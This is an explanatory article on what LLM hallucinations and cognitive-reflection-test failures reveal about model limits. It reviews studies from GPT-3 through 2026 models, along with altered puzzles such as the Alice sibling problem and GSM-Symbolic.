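# Hallucination and cognitive reflection failures as evidence about the limits of large language models

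## What are hallucinations and reflection tests, and what would make a failure structural?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Two of their mistakes have drawn more comment than most. One is hallucination, in which the model presents something plausible but false, such as an invented court case or a wrong date of birth, in the same tone as a true statement. The other occurs on short puzzles from psychology, especially the cognitive reflection test (CRT), in which every question has a tempting wrong answer that earlier LLMs often gave.

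Some critics read both failures as signs that LLMs lack something that more data and bigger networks cannot supply. If so, each new generation of models will keep making the same kinds of errors. Otherwise, the errors will pass as models improve, or developers can fix them by changing how they train, score and equip the models. A single wrong answer cannot show which view is right, because it looks the same whatever caused it.

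### How a language model arrives at an answer

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers on different tries.

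Each run goes through the network's layers in one direction only. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, took this to mean that an LLM has no built-in way to re-examine an assumption or try an alternative. But they added that at every step the network processes the question again, together with everything it has written so far, so the text can serve as a notepad.

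The probabilities come from two stages of training. During pretraining, a developer feeds the network a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that real text becomes more probable. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x), where x is a piece of real text and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it. The formula has no term for truth, so true statements become more probable only to the extent that they recur in the corpus or follow from its patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the corpus contains examples of fluent writing, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

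The result, which researchers call a base model, continues text. Post-training uses example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards to turn it into a model that answers questions. Developers also use this stage to reduce falsehoods, so a chatbot's errors reflect both what its base model learned and what post-training rewarded.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes in the notepad before its final answer. A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to write a long chain of thought first. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card separates fast models, named gpt-5-main, from "thinking" models, named gpt-5-thinking. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote before reasoning models arrived, so their remarks on what LLMs lack describe an earlier generation of models.

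### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. The term is established but not very good, since the phenomenon doesn't resemble human perceptual experience. A spelling mistake is an error but not a hallucination. Many cases are borderline, because a long answer may mix several vague claims, some of them half right. A rival definition counts any output that neither the training data nor the prompt supports, whether or not it is true.

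*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of an answer that contradicts the world. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, with a year, and none got either right. Invented details such as titles, citations or legal cases are called fabrications. They belong to a wider class of errors about the outside world, called extrinsic hallucinations.

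An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, and two rival systems did no better, with answers as high as 7. The mistake is less strange than it looks, because the model receives the word as tokens rather than letters, in this case something like D, EEP, SEE and K, and must have learned how each token is spelled from elsewhere.

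The letter-count question contains everything needed to answer it, and a model that spells the word out can get it right. A model can't work out a birthday that was missing from its training data, so it should look the date up or abstain (decline to answer). Anyone making a claim about what hallucination reveals has to specify which of these situations it concerns.

### The cognitive reflection test

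Shane Frederick, then at the MIT Sloan School of Management, introduced the CRT for human beings. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, set three problems, which run as follows in paraphrase:

- A bat and a ball together cost $1.10. The bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost?
- Five machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. How many minutes would 100 machines need to make 100 widgets?
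- A patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How many days did it take to cover half the lake?

The intuitive answers are 10 cents, 100 minutes and 24 days, and all three are wrong. Let the ball cost x dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and together they cost x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10. So 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05, which means the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents and the bat $1.00, the total would be right but the difference would be only 90 cents. In the widget problem, each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes. The lily pads double every day, so they covered half the lake on day 47, the day before they covered all of it.

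Psychologists call the tempting response the intuitive answer, or the lure answer. The usual explanation for it distinguishes two kinds of thinking, which Stanovich and West named System 1 and System 2 in 2000. System 1 is fast and effortless, as when a student recognises a teacher's face. System 2 is slow and deliberate. Frederick illustrates it with finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. No number comes to mind, so a person either works through a procedure to reach 138.43 or has no answer. On CRT problems, System 1 does produce a number, but it is wrong, and the person has to use System 2 to reject it. The test is meant to measure what Frederick defines as the ability or disposition to reflect on a question and hold back the first response.

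He had four reasons for thinking that the lure really does come first:

- Wrong answers cluster on the lure, although people could go wrong in any number of ways.
- People who got the bat-and-ball problem right had often written 10 cents and crossed it out, and never the other way round.
- Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Someone who has just caught a mistake knows that there is one to make.
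- People do better on a version with awkward numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. No easy wrong answer offers itself there, so they calculate.

Psychologists have read the lure answer as a failure to check, because subtracting one price from the other is enough to expose the mistake. Such failures are very common. Across 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, the average score was 1.24 out of 3. A third got nothing right, and 17% got everything right. At MIT, the best performer among the places Frederick tested, fewer than half had a perfect score. An LLM that answers "10 cents" is making a mistake that many educated people make, so the answer is a poor basis for claiming that machines lack something people have.

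Later work complicates the idea that people get these puzzles wrong only because they don't check their answers. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* reports that Andrew Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, while another group reached those prices by solving a version of the puzzle incorrectly. When asked whether the prices differed by $100, hardly anyone in the first group said yes, but three-quarters of the people who had produced the prices themselves defended them. Time pressure lowered scores a good deal, but encouraging people to take longer barely raised them. Many of these people did look at the sum again, and their first answer influenced how they judged it.

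The seven studies in *The Smart System 1* (2019) challenge the view that sound reasoning needs slow thought to correct fast thought, and point to correct answers that come intuitively. Meyer is sceptical of an earlier finding of this kind because its participants saw many variants of the problem and may have learned how to solve it. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* says it is an oversimplification to treat the answer "10 cents" as an unchecked intuition. These doubts don't make the CRT useless, but a lure answer alone is weak evidence about the process that produced it, even in humans.

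The process behind an answer is in one respect easier to infer for an LLM than for a person. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that a person might give the lure answer after slow reasoning that went wrong, whereas a model that writes no intermediate steps can only have produced its answer by something like System 1. They use "intuition" for convenience and do not claim that the model thinks as people do. The test also has two weaknesses when used on LLMs. Its problems require some arithmetic, so a model might fail because its arithmetic is poor. A model might also pass by recall, because the original problems and their solutions were probably in its training data, which is called contamination.

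### Four diagnoses and what each predicts

A model's failure in one of these ways has four broad explanations, which differ in what should fix it. A *scaling shortfall* disappears with more parameters, data or training compute and no other change. An *incentive shortfall* disappears when training or scoring rewards different behaviour in the same kind of model. A *missing component* can be supplied by adding search, tools or time to reason. A *structural gap* remains regardless of scale, training or additions, because of the kind of system the model is.

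| Diagnosis | As models grow | When developers change the rewards | When the model gets search, tools or time to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling shortfall | Errors fall towards zero | Little change at a fixed size | Possibly some help, but growth alone would do |
| Incentive shortfall | Errors persist while the old rewards stay in place | Errors drop sharply, even in small models | Errors persist wherever the addition yields no answer |
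| Missing component | Errors fall slowly or level off | The model may abstain more, but solves little more | Errors drop sharply |
| Structural gap | Errors persist | Errors persist | Errors persist, perhaps on new cases after developers fix the old ones |

Spelling is the standard example of a problem that larger models solve. OpenAI groups it with matching parentheses, saying that both follow consistent patterns and so errors in them disappear as models get larger, whereas rare and arbitrary facts such as a pet's birthday follow no pattern. But *Even GPT-5.2 Can’t Count to Five* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, a far larger and later system than the early chatbots, could still misjudge whether a short string of parentheses balances. The two claims can both be true, because writing balanced parentheses in ordinary text is a different task from judging a strange string of them. A claim that errors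 disappear with scale therefore applies only to a particular task at a particular difficulty. Larger models also don't always do better at first. The smallest GPT models were too incoherent to give the intuitive wrong answers that the CRT is designed to elicit, and somewhat larger ones gave them constantly. Comparing only two sizes can therefore suggest the wrong trend, so a test needs to cover a wide range of sizes.

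The case for blaming incentives starts from how tests award marks. If a correct answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, a blind guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of scoring and abstention has none. OpenAI compares two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
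| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On this evidence, the newer model knew no more than o4-mini, but its error rate was about a third as high. It got roughly 46% of the questions it answered right, against 24% for o4-mini. An incentive shortfall would predict this pattern, but the pattern does not prove one, because the two models differ in more than their rewards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) go further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describing hallucination as a product of training objectives and scoring "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Most of them worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in that conclusion, though their argument does not depend on who makes it.

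Search is the clearest example of a missing component. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that GPT-5 Thinking with web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of the benchmark's entries are probably faulty, so that is close to the highest possible score. Time to reason can help in a similar way. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out DEEPSEEK letter by letter and reliably counted one D where DeepSeek-V3 had failed.

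The comparison between R1 and V3 doesn't isolate the effect of more time, though, because R1 had also been trained to use that time. Its success is therefore consistent with either a change of incentives or an added component. A better experiment would keep the model fixed and vary only whether it is allowed to write out its steps. Hagendorff and colleagues ran such experiments on the CRT.

Kalai and colleagues give a small example of what a structural gap would look like, in which the limit can be proved. A trigram model, a type that was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose it has to complete two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", which appear equally often. The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". But the model's input is "out of" in both cases, so it must give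 "her" the same probability, p, after either sentence, and "his" the same probability, q. Since p and q cannot add up to more than 1, its average rate of correct answers, (p + q)/2, is at most one half. More text or better rewards would not raise this limit, because the model's input doesn't include the word that determines the right answer.

Modern LLMs read far more than two words back, so this particular limit does not apply to them. But someone who claims that LLMs have a structural gap should be able to identify the equivalent of the missing pronoun, not just list wrong answers.

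The definition also has a difficulty. A small program that copied the pronoun to the end of the sentence would fix even the trigram model's failure. Whether that program adds a component or makes a different system is partly a matter of choice, and people who agree on every test result can still disagree about it. The four diagnoses count search and tools as legitimate additions, which makes a structural gap harder to establish. By that standard, a critic who says only that the bare network will never suffice, but expects a network with search to succeed, is proposing a missing component.

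Calling a failure structural is a claim about every possible model of a kind, so neither one failing model nor ten can establish it, though failures that persist after each attempted remedy make it more likely. One real cure is enough to refute the claim for that failure, but memorising the answer "5 cents" does not count as a cure. Some questions, such as one about an unlisted birthday, have no findable answer, so no system could answer them. On these questions, a fair test checks whether the model can abstain, so a structural claim about hallucination has to be about abstention rather than missing knowledge.

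### Why the two failures belong in one discussion

A careful person about to say that the ball costs 10 cents would stop and subtract, and if asked for a stranger's birthday, would notice that they had never learned it. In both situations, LLMs have often given a fluent answer with nothing in the wording to warn the reader. Critics cite the two failures together because they look alike, which is also a good reason to examine them side by side.

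Hallucinations and failures on the cognitive reflection test (CRT) may not share a cause. The bat-and-ball problem contains all the information needed to solve it, and the solution takes two lines of algebra. A question about someone's birthday contains almost none of the information needed to answer it, so if a model doesn't know the date, further reasoning only produces a more elaborate guess. Researchers classify letter-counting errors as hallucinations, yet writing out the steps helps with these errors much as it does with CRT problems, which is another reason to doubt the grouping. If letting a model write out its steps fixed its errors on the puzzles but left invented birthdays as frequent as before, that would be evidence against a common cause. It would also be evidence against one if a model learned to say "I don't know" about birthdays but still answered that the ball costs 10 cents.

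## How have GPT models done on the cognitive reflection test?

GPT-3 gave the lure answer to all three of Frederick's problems. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the problems to Davinci, the largest version of the model, with 175 billion parameters. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero so that the model would give the same answer each time. The CRT was part of a set of 12 classic psychology problems. GPT-3 solved six, and its six mistakes were all ones that people commonly make.

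Three answers are very little data. A model that gave the intuitive wrong answer only 37% of the time would still give it three times in a row about once in every 20 attempts. Binz and Schulz also raise the possibility that the questions were in GPT-3's training data. Such contamination usually makes a model look better than it is, but here it could also explain the mistake. People who write about the bat-and-ball problem mention the wrong answer, 10 cents, as well as the right one, 5 cents, and GPT-3 may have memorized the wrong one.

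A score of zero out of three is hard to interpret even when a person gets it. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026), a study of human decisions, used a five-problem version partly because the original test has floor effects, meaning that so many people score at the bottom that the test can't distinguish between them.

### 150 new problems

Hagendorff and colleagues dealt with much of this by making 150 new CRT problems, 50 on the pattern of each of Frederick's three:

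- Price problems follow the bat and ball. A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more. The camera costs 20 cents, and the lure is 40 cents.
- Machine problems follow the widgets. If 7 people need 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, then 4 people need 7 hours to tailor 4 jackets. The lure is 4 hours.
- Doubling problems follow the lily pads. A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, so it half fills the cave on day 59. The lure is 30 days.

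The researchers generated the price and machine problems automatically, and freelancers who did not know the hypothesis wrote the doubling problems. The freelancers also wrote 50 semantic illusions, questions that contain a hidden false assumption and need no arithmetic. The classic example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People tend to answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's.

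The researchers gave all 200 questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, again at temperature zero. They sorted the answers by hand into correct, lure and atypical (wrong in some other way). For comparison, they recruited 500 people online and gave each of them one question of each kind. They excluded 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help. The remaining 455 got 38% of the CRT problems right and gave the lure answer to 55%. Frederick's respondents had averaged 41% correct, so the new problems were about as hard as the old ones.

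| | CRT: correct | CRT: lure | Illusions: correct | Illusions: lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-babbage | 15% | under 5% | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 4% | 70% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% | 72% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% | 24% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% | 10% |
| Humans | 38% | 55% | 26% | 64% |

### The lure answers rose with size, then fell

The smallest models mostly failed to understand the CRT problems. When asked about the bats in the cave, GPT-1 replied "a lot", and a version of GPT-2 replied that the colony would take 60 days to double in size. GPT-3-babbage guessed about 10 days. Babbage and Curie, the middle sizes of GPT-3, got 15% of the problems right, but all except one of those correct answers were to machine problems. These models tended to repeat whichever number occurred most often in a question, and that number happens to be the right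 answer to a machine problem.

The larger models were better at interpreting the questions, but they also gave the lure answer more often. The rate rose from 21% with Curie to between 70% and 90% with the various versions of Davinci, well above the human rate. Davinci-003 gave the lure on all 50 price problems, while people gave it on 60% of them. To give the lure answer "30 days", a model has to identify that the question is about half of something and that the relevant number is 60, which the smaller models often failed to do.

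The best comparison for isolating the effect of size is between the first (001) versions of Curie and Davinci, because they belong to the same series. Lure answers rose from 21% with Curie to about 70% with Davinci, so scale alone at first made this error more common. Later Davinci versions gave even more lure answers, but OpenAI had also changed their post-training, so that increase can't be attributed to size alone. A critic who plotted lure answers against model size in 2022 would have seen them rise, and could have made a plausible case that bigger models would only get worse.

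This trend ended with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-3.5 solved 59% of the problems, and ChatGPT-4 solved 96% (the paper also gives 95%) without a single lure answer. ChatGPT-3.5's results varied widely by problem type. It solved all the price problems, none of which davinci-003 had solved, but only about a quarter of the machine problems, where it did worse than people. All of its lure answers were on machine problems.

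Hagendorff and colleagues argue that poor arithmetic can't explain the earlier failures, because in a doubling problem, subtracting 1 from 60 to get the right answer is no harder than halving 60 to get the wrong one. This seems right for the doubling problems but is less convincing for the price problems, where the correct answer takes one more step than the tempting wrong answer. If T is the total price and d is the difference between the two prices, the cheaper item costs (T − d)/2, as in the bat-and-ball problem. The tempting wrong answer is T − d, which comes from doing the subtraction but leaving out the halving.

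### Did writing out the steps make the difference?

Davinci-003 would reply with only an answer, such as "30 days". ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out some working in 97% of its answers and ChatGPT-4 in 85%, so the working was an obvious possible explanation for the improvement. Hagendorff and colleagues tested this by making the older model show its working and stopping the newer ones from doing so.

They first added the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to davinci-003's questions. The model then wrote out steps every time.

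| Davinci-003 | Correct, plain question | Correct, told to use algebra | Lure, plain question | Lure, told to use algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price problems | 0% | 42% | 100% | 14% |
| Machine problems | 2% | 26% | 56% | 22% |
| Doubling problems | 12% | 16% | 84% | 52% |
| All | 5% | 28% | 80% | 29% |

The instruction cut lure answers by 51 percentage points but raised correct answers by only 23. Atypical errors rose from 15% to 43%, because the model often set up the problem badly or made a mistake partway through. So davinci-003 gave answers without working them out when it could have, and it also wasn't very good at working them out.

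The experiment has a flaw, because the prompt "Let's use algebra" both gives the model room to write out its steps and suggests a method. Algebra suits the price problems much better than the doubling problems, and correct answers rose by 42 points on the price problems but only 4 on the doubling problems. Some of the gain may therefore come from the suggested method. A neutral instruction to write out the steps would have separated the two effects.

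In the reverse experiment, the ChatGPT models were told to give the shortest possible answer without explaining their reasoning, and neither wrote out any steps. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and lure answers reappeared in 10% of cases. It still solved every doubling problem, so the decline came entirely from the price and machine problems. GPT-4 evidently still had some tendency to give lure answers, which writing out the steps had hidden. But its 88% score without written steps was more than twice the human score, so writing out steps can account for only a small part of GPT-4's lead over davinci-003.

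ChatGPT-3.5's overall score didn't change significantly, but the breakdown by type suggests that its score on price problems fell from 100% to 80% while its score on doubling problems rose from 56% to 88%. These figures are approximate because the breakdown doesn't add up exactly to the paper's totals. If they are roughly right, writing out the steps was making ChatGPT-3.5 worse at doubling problems, perhaps because it turned a simple subtraction into an exercise with powers and logarithms. In one correct answer, it computed half of 2 to the power of 60 and took the logarithm to get 59.

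### Examples in the prompt

Davinci-003 could also learn to avoid the lure without writing any steps. Hagendorff and colleagues put other problems of the same type, with their correct answers, before each question. This added to the model's input without changing its parameters.

On machine problems, accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples. On doubling problems, it rose from 12% to 92% after seven, and on price problems, from 0% to about 78% after 30. The types with more complicated shortcuts took more examples. The model can solve a machine problem by repeating the duration in the question, a doubling problem by subtracting one from the total time, and a price problem by subtracting and then halving.

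The researchers call this improving the model's intuition, by analogy with people who have seen similar puzzles before. The result is good evidence that davinci-003's architecture didn't force it to give the lure, since the same network with the same parameters could be made to give either answer. It is much weaker evidence that the model understood the problems, because after two examples a model could easily copy the pattern "repeat the duration" without any idea of how machines share out work. Altering the puzzles so that the pattern gives the wrong answer would test whether the model understood them.

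### Questions with a false assumption

The semantic illusions address the worry that the CRT problems are all mathematical and very alike. One illusion asks which famous artist designed la Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid". The lure is "Antoni Gaudí", who did design the church, but in Barcelona. If a model gave that answer, the researchers reset the model and asked where the church is. If it didn't know, they reclassified its original answer as atypical. In the remaining lure answers, the model had therefore accepted a false statement even though it could give the true one when asked directly.

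These questions therefore fall between the CRT and hallucination. The model has the fact it needs, just as it has all the numbers on the CRT, but a reader who trusts its answer can come away with a false belief about the world, as with a hallucination.

Scores followed much the same pattern as on the CRT, except that smaller models were already falling for the illusions. Babbage gave the tempting wrong answer to 46% of the illusions, compared with under 5% of the CRT problems. This is probably because naming Gaudí takes only recall, so even a fairly weak model could produce the wrong answer. The rate rose to 72% with davinci-003, then fell to 24% with ChatGPT-3.5 and 10% with ChatGPT-4.

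Davinci-003 also improved when the researchers told it to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions. Correct answers rose from 18% to 54%. With ten or more solved examples in the prompt, they rose to over 64%. Both methods partly reveal what kind of trap to expect. All 50 questions contained a false assumption, so a model that objected to every question would have scored 100%, and the test can't measure how often a model would start objecting to valid questions.

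The lure may not always be a bad answer here. People in conversation often overlook small slips, and Hagendorff and colleagues ask whether a language model should do the same. Someone who writes "Madrid" by mistake may only want the architect's name. But a model that accepts false premises will confirm people's errors, and most users would presumably prefer to be corrected.

### What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT?

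Lure answers on the CRT fell from 80% with davinci-003 to 15% with ChatGPT-3.5, but model size probably wasn't the cause. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning davinci-003 for chat, so the two models are likely to be about the same size.

They offer two other explanations, both of which they call speculation. One is that OpenAI extended its use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. OpenAI had used this method for davinci-003 too, but for ChatGPT it also had human trainers write both sides of conversations. The other is that ChatGPT's training included enough CRT-like puzzles for it to learn the shortcuts, as davinci-003 did from a handful of examples. This second explanation fits the CRT better than the semantic illusions, which are too varied to share a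 shortcut. Since scores on both tests jumped at the same point, practice on such puzzles is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

ChatGPT got better rewards and the habit of writing out steps at the same time, and OpenAI published too little about its training to settle which one reduced the failures. This uncertainty matters less for the question of limits, because both explanations are about training. On these 200 questions, a failure that had got worse with scale mostly went away in a model of the same basic kind. That is hard to reconcile with a structural gap, at least if the gap is supposed to produce lure answers on questions like these. It also doesn't fit a simple lack of scale.

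### Results from 2026

The scores from 2022 and 2023 are now out of date. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *COGGYM* that a study of a few models at one date soon loses its relevance. GPT-3's score of 5% is still useful for understanding how the error arose, but it doesn't show how current models perform.

In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave much newer models eight reflection problems, four from an established test, the CRT2, and four assembled for the study. One CRT2 problem asks for the volume of dirt in a hole that measures 3 feet in every direction. The lure is 27 cubic feet, but a hole has no dirt in it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the lure once in 2,400 answers, and never in the 1,200 it gave with reasoning switched off. GPT-4 had given the lure 10% of the time when it couldn't write out steps, although on different problems.

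Weatherhead and colleagues were testing whether LLMs can stand in for human participants, so every model played a person with a given age, personality and level of cognitive reflection. This makes the result stronger, because GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the lure even when its character was supposed to be unreflective. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went further and answered every problem correctly in all four of its main runs, each with 471 characters. It gave lure answers only when the researchers told it that plausible wrong answers counted as playing the role correctly, and then in 10.2% of cases.

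Other recent models did give lure answers. Claude Fable 5 gave them 36% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 17% of the time on the same 150 characters. When the researchers turned off Sonnet 5's thinking, its lure answers dropped from 17% to 2%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's dropped from 13% to 1%. If a lack of reflection had caused these answers, turning off thinking should have produced more of them, so it would be a mistake to read them as failures like GPT-3's. A more natural reading is that the models used their thinking to work out what an unreflective person would say, although the study didn't test this. In 2022 it was reasonable to infer that an LLM's lure answer could only come from something like System 1, because the models wrote no steps, but that inference doesn't work for a model that thinks before it answers.

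The study also includes new scores from 473 adults in Britain and the United States. Contamination is a problem for human scores too, since between 41% and 75% of participants had already seen each CRT2 item.

| Human answers | Correct | Lure | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT2, as answered | 72% | 23% | 5% |
| CRT2, estimated for people who had seen none of it | 60% | 33% | 6% |
| Newly assembled problems | 36% | 41% | 23% |

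The adjustment is a statistical estimate, and it may miss other differences between people who have seen such puzzles before and people who haven't. Still, comparing a model's score on well-known puzzles with people's raw score probably favors the people. Only 8% of participants solved all four of the newly assembled problems, which far fewer of them had seen before.

A model that gives the same wrong answer as people may not work the way people do. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with humans on 13 other psychological tasks. One task asks whether a letter matches the one two places back. People and models both wrongly reported matches for decoys, which match a letter in some other position. But the models also reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people, so they were making a more general error that the decoys alone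 would not have revealed. The early CRT results need similar caution, because davinci-003's overall lure rate was within 25 percentage points of the human rate even though it gave the lure answer on every price problem.

A model can also do almost perfectly on the CRT and still fall for lures elsewhere. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turned Hagendorff and colleagues' 150 problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option in a single call without writing any reasoning. Jev chose the right answer 99% of the time. It also got 96% right on control versions in which the intuitive answer was correct, so it wasn't just avoiding the obvious option. Jev's scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's 96%, because Jev only had to check the answers it was given and didn't have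 to come up with one. The problems had also been public for years when Jev was tested.

Yang and colleagues then had Jev play simple two-player games in which it could see all the payoffs but not its opponent's move. The lure was the action with the best average payoff, which is a poor choice when another action does better against the move a rational opponent will make. In games of that kind, Jev picked the lure between 53% and 71% of the time, depending on how many steps of reasoning the game required. Yet when the researchers asked it separately what the opponent would do, it was right 90% of the time. When they gave the unchanged model its own prediction in a second call, it chose correctly in 94% of these games, up from 33%.

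## Do models that pass still fail when familiar puzzles are altered?

A model that answers "5 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem may have worked out the answer, applied a learned rule for price puzzles or recalled the famous solution. Even a near-perfect CRT score doesn't show which it did. Researchers try to find out by altering a puzzle so that these methods give different answers.

The learned rule is to subtract and then halve. Two small edits to the problem are enough to separate the three routes:

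| Version | Recall | Learned rule | Working it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total $1.10, bat costs a dollar more than the ball | 5 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Total $1.40, bat costs a dollar more than the ball | 5 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Total $1.10, bat costs a dollar | 5 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents |

Models that score well on Hagendorff and colleagues' 150 new problems can't simply be recalling "5 cents", but they may have learned to subtract the difference from the total and halve the remainder. That rule fails if the puzzle says the bat costs "a dollar" instead of "a dollar more than the ball", because nothing needs to be halved.

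But an edit that removes the trick is a fairly easy test for people. The correct answer, 10 cents, is also the first one that comes to mind, so people can get the altered puzzle right without checking. A person who answers "10 cents" may therefore have read no more carefully than a model that answers "5 cents", even though the model has plainly been misled by the puzzle's resemblance to a famous text.

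### New numbers for Alice's family

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) wrote their own short problem for *Alice in Wonderland* and varied only its details. In one version, Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. In general it is M + 1, where M is the number of Alice's sisters. The tempting answer is M, the number given in the question, and it was the models' most common wrong answer.

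The researchers wrote four versions and ran each at least 30 times under three instructions, one of which told the model to think carefully and double-check. Most models were right less than 20% of the time, and some were never right. GPT-4o averaged 65% and Claude 3 Opus 43%. Accuracy also varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother.

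To find out what was going wrong, the researchers asked simpler questions about similar families, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Most models scored close to 100%, including some that had scored zero on the original problem. The question about girls has the same answer as the original, M + 1, and also requires counting Alice as a girl. So the models could do the addition and handle the family terms. They apparently went wrong when they had to count Alice as one of her brother's sisters.

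Ambiguous wording can't explain why GPT-4 solved one version and failed another. The answer does assume that all the children have the same parents, but that ambiguity is the same in all four versions. The swings also persisted when Nezhurina and colleagues wrote a version about friends, which states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends.

The small number of versions is a more serious problem. The researchers ran each one often enough to show that the swings were not chance, but four versions are too few to show what caused them. The versions differ in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, as well as in the numbers. When the researchers added the redundant sentence "Alice is female", GPT-4o did well on the versions with one or two sisters and much worse on those with four or six, which could be a real pattern or a coincidence.

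Nezhurina and colleagues describe the problem as easy for humans, but their main results compare models only with one another. Most adults would probably score above 43%, but a measured human score would be better than a guess, because the bat-and-ball problem also looks easy and many people get it wrong.

They didn't conclude that the models could not reason at all. When the better models gave the right answer, their written steps were mostly right too. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved a much harder problem about counting cousins nearly every time, across six versions of it. But on another problem, about overlapping circles of colleagues, its success rate ranged from under 60% to over 80% depending on one number in the problem.

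Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 40% on the cousins, well above most of its rivals. But Anthropic released it after the Alice problem became public, and the researchers suspect that its training data included similar tasks. Contamination can therefore affect altered puzzles too, once they have been public for a while.

### School arithmetic with an irrelevant clause

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Apple, uses many more altered problems. It starts from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that had probably leaked into training data. The researchers turned 100 of its questions into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times, producing 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

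In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
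| Gemma2-27b | 92% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and concluded that LLMs imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. The evidence for this varies a lot between the columns.

New names and numbers made little difference to the best models. The drops among smaller models look more like contamination, but Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov challenged the statistics behind them in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). If a model has a fixed chance p of solving each question, its score on 100 questions will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/100). For Phi-3-mini, with p = 0.807, that is about 4 points. Mirzadeh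 and colleagues report a spread of about 3 points across its 50 tests, so the variation they found "noticeable" is no larger than chance would produce. The score on the original 100 questions also has a chance error, which their significance test left out.

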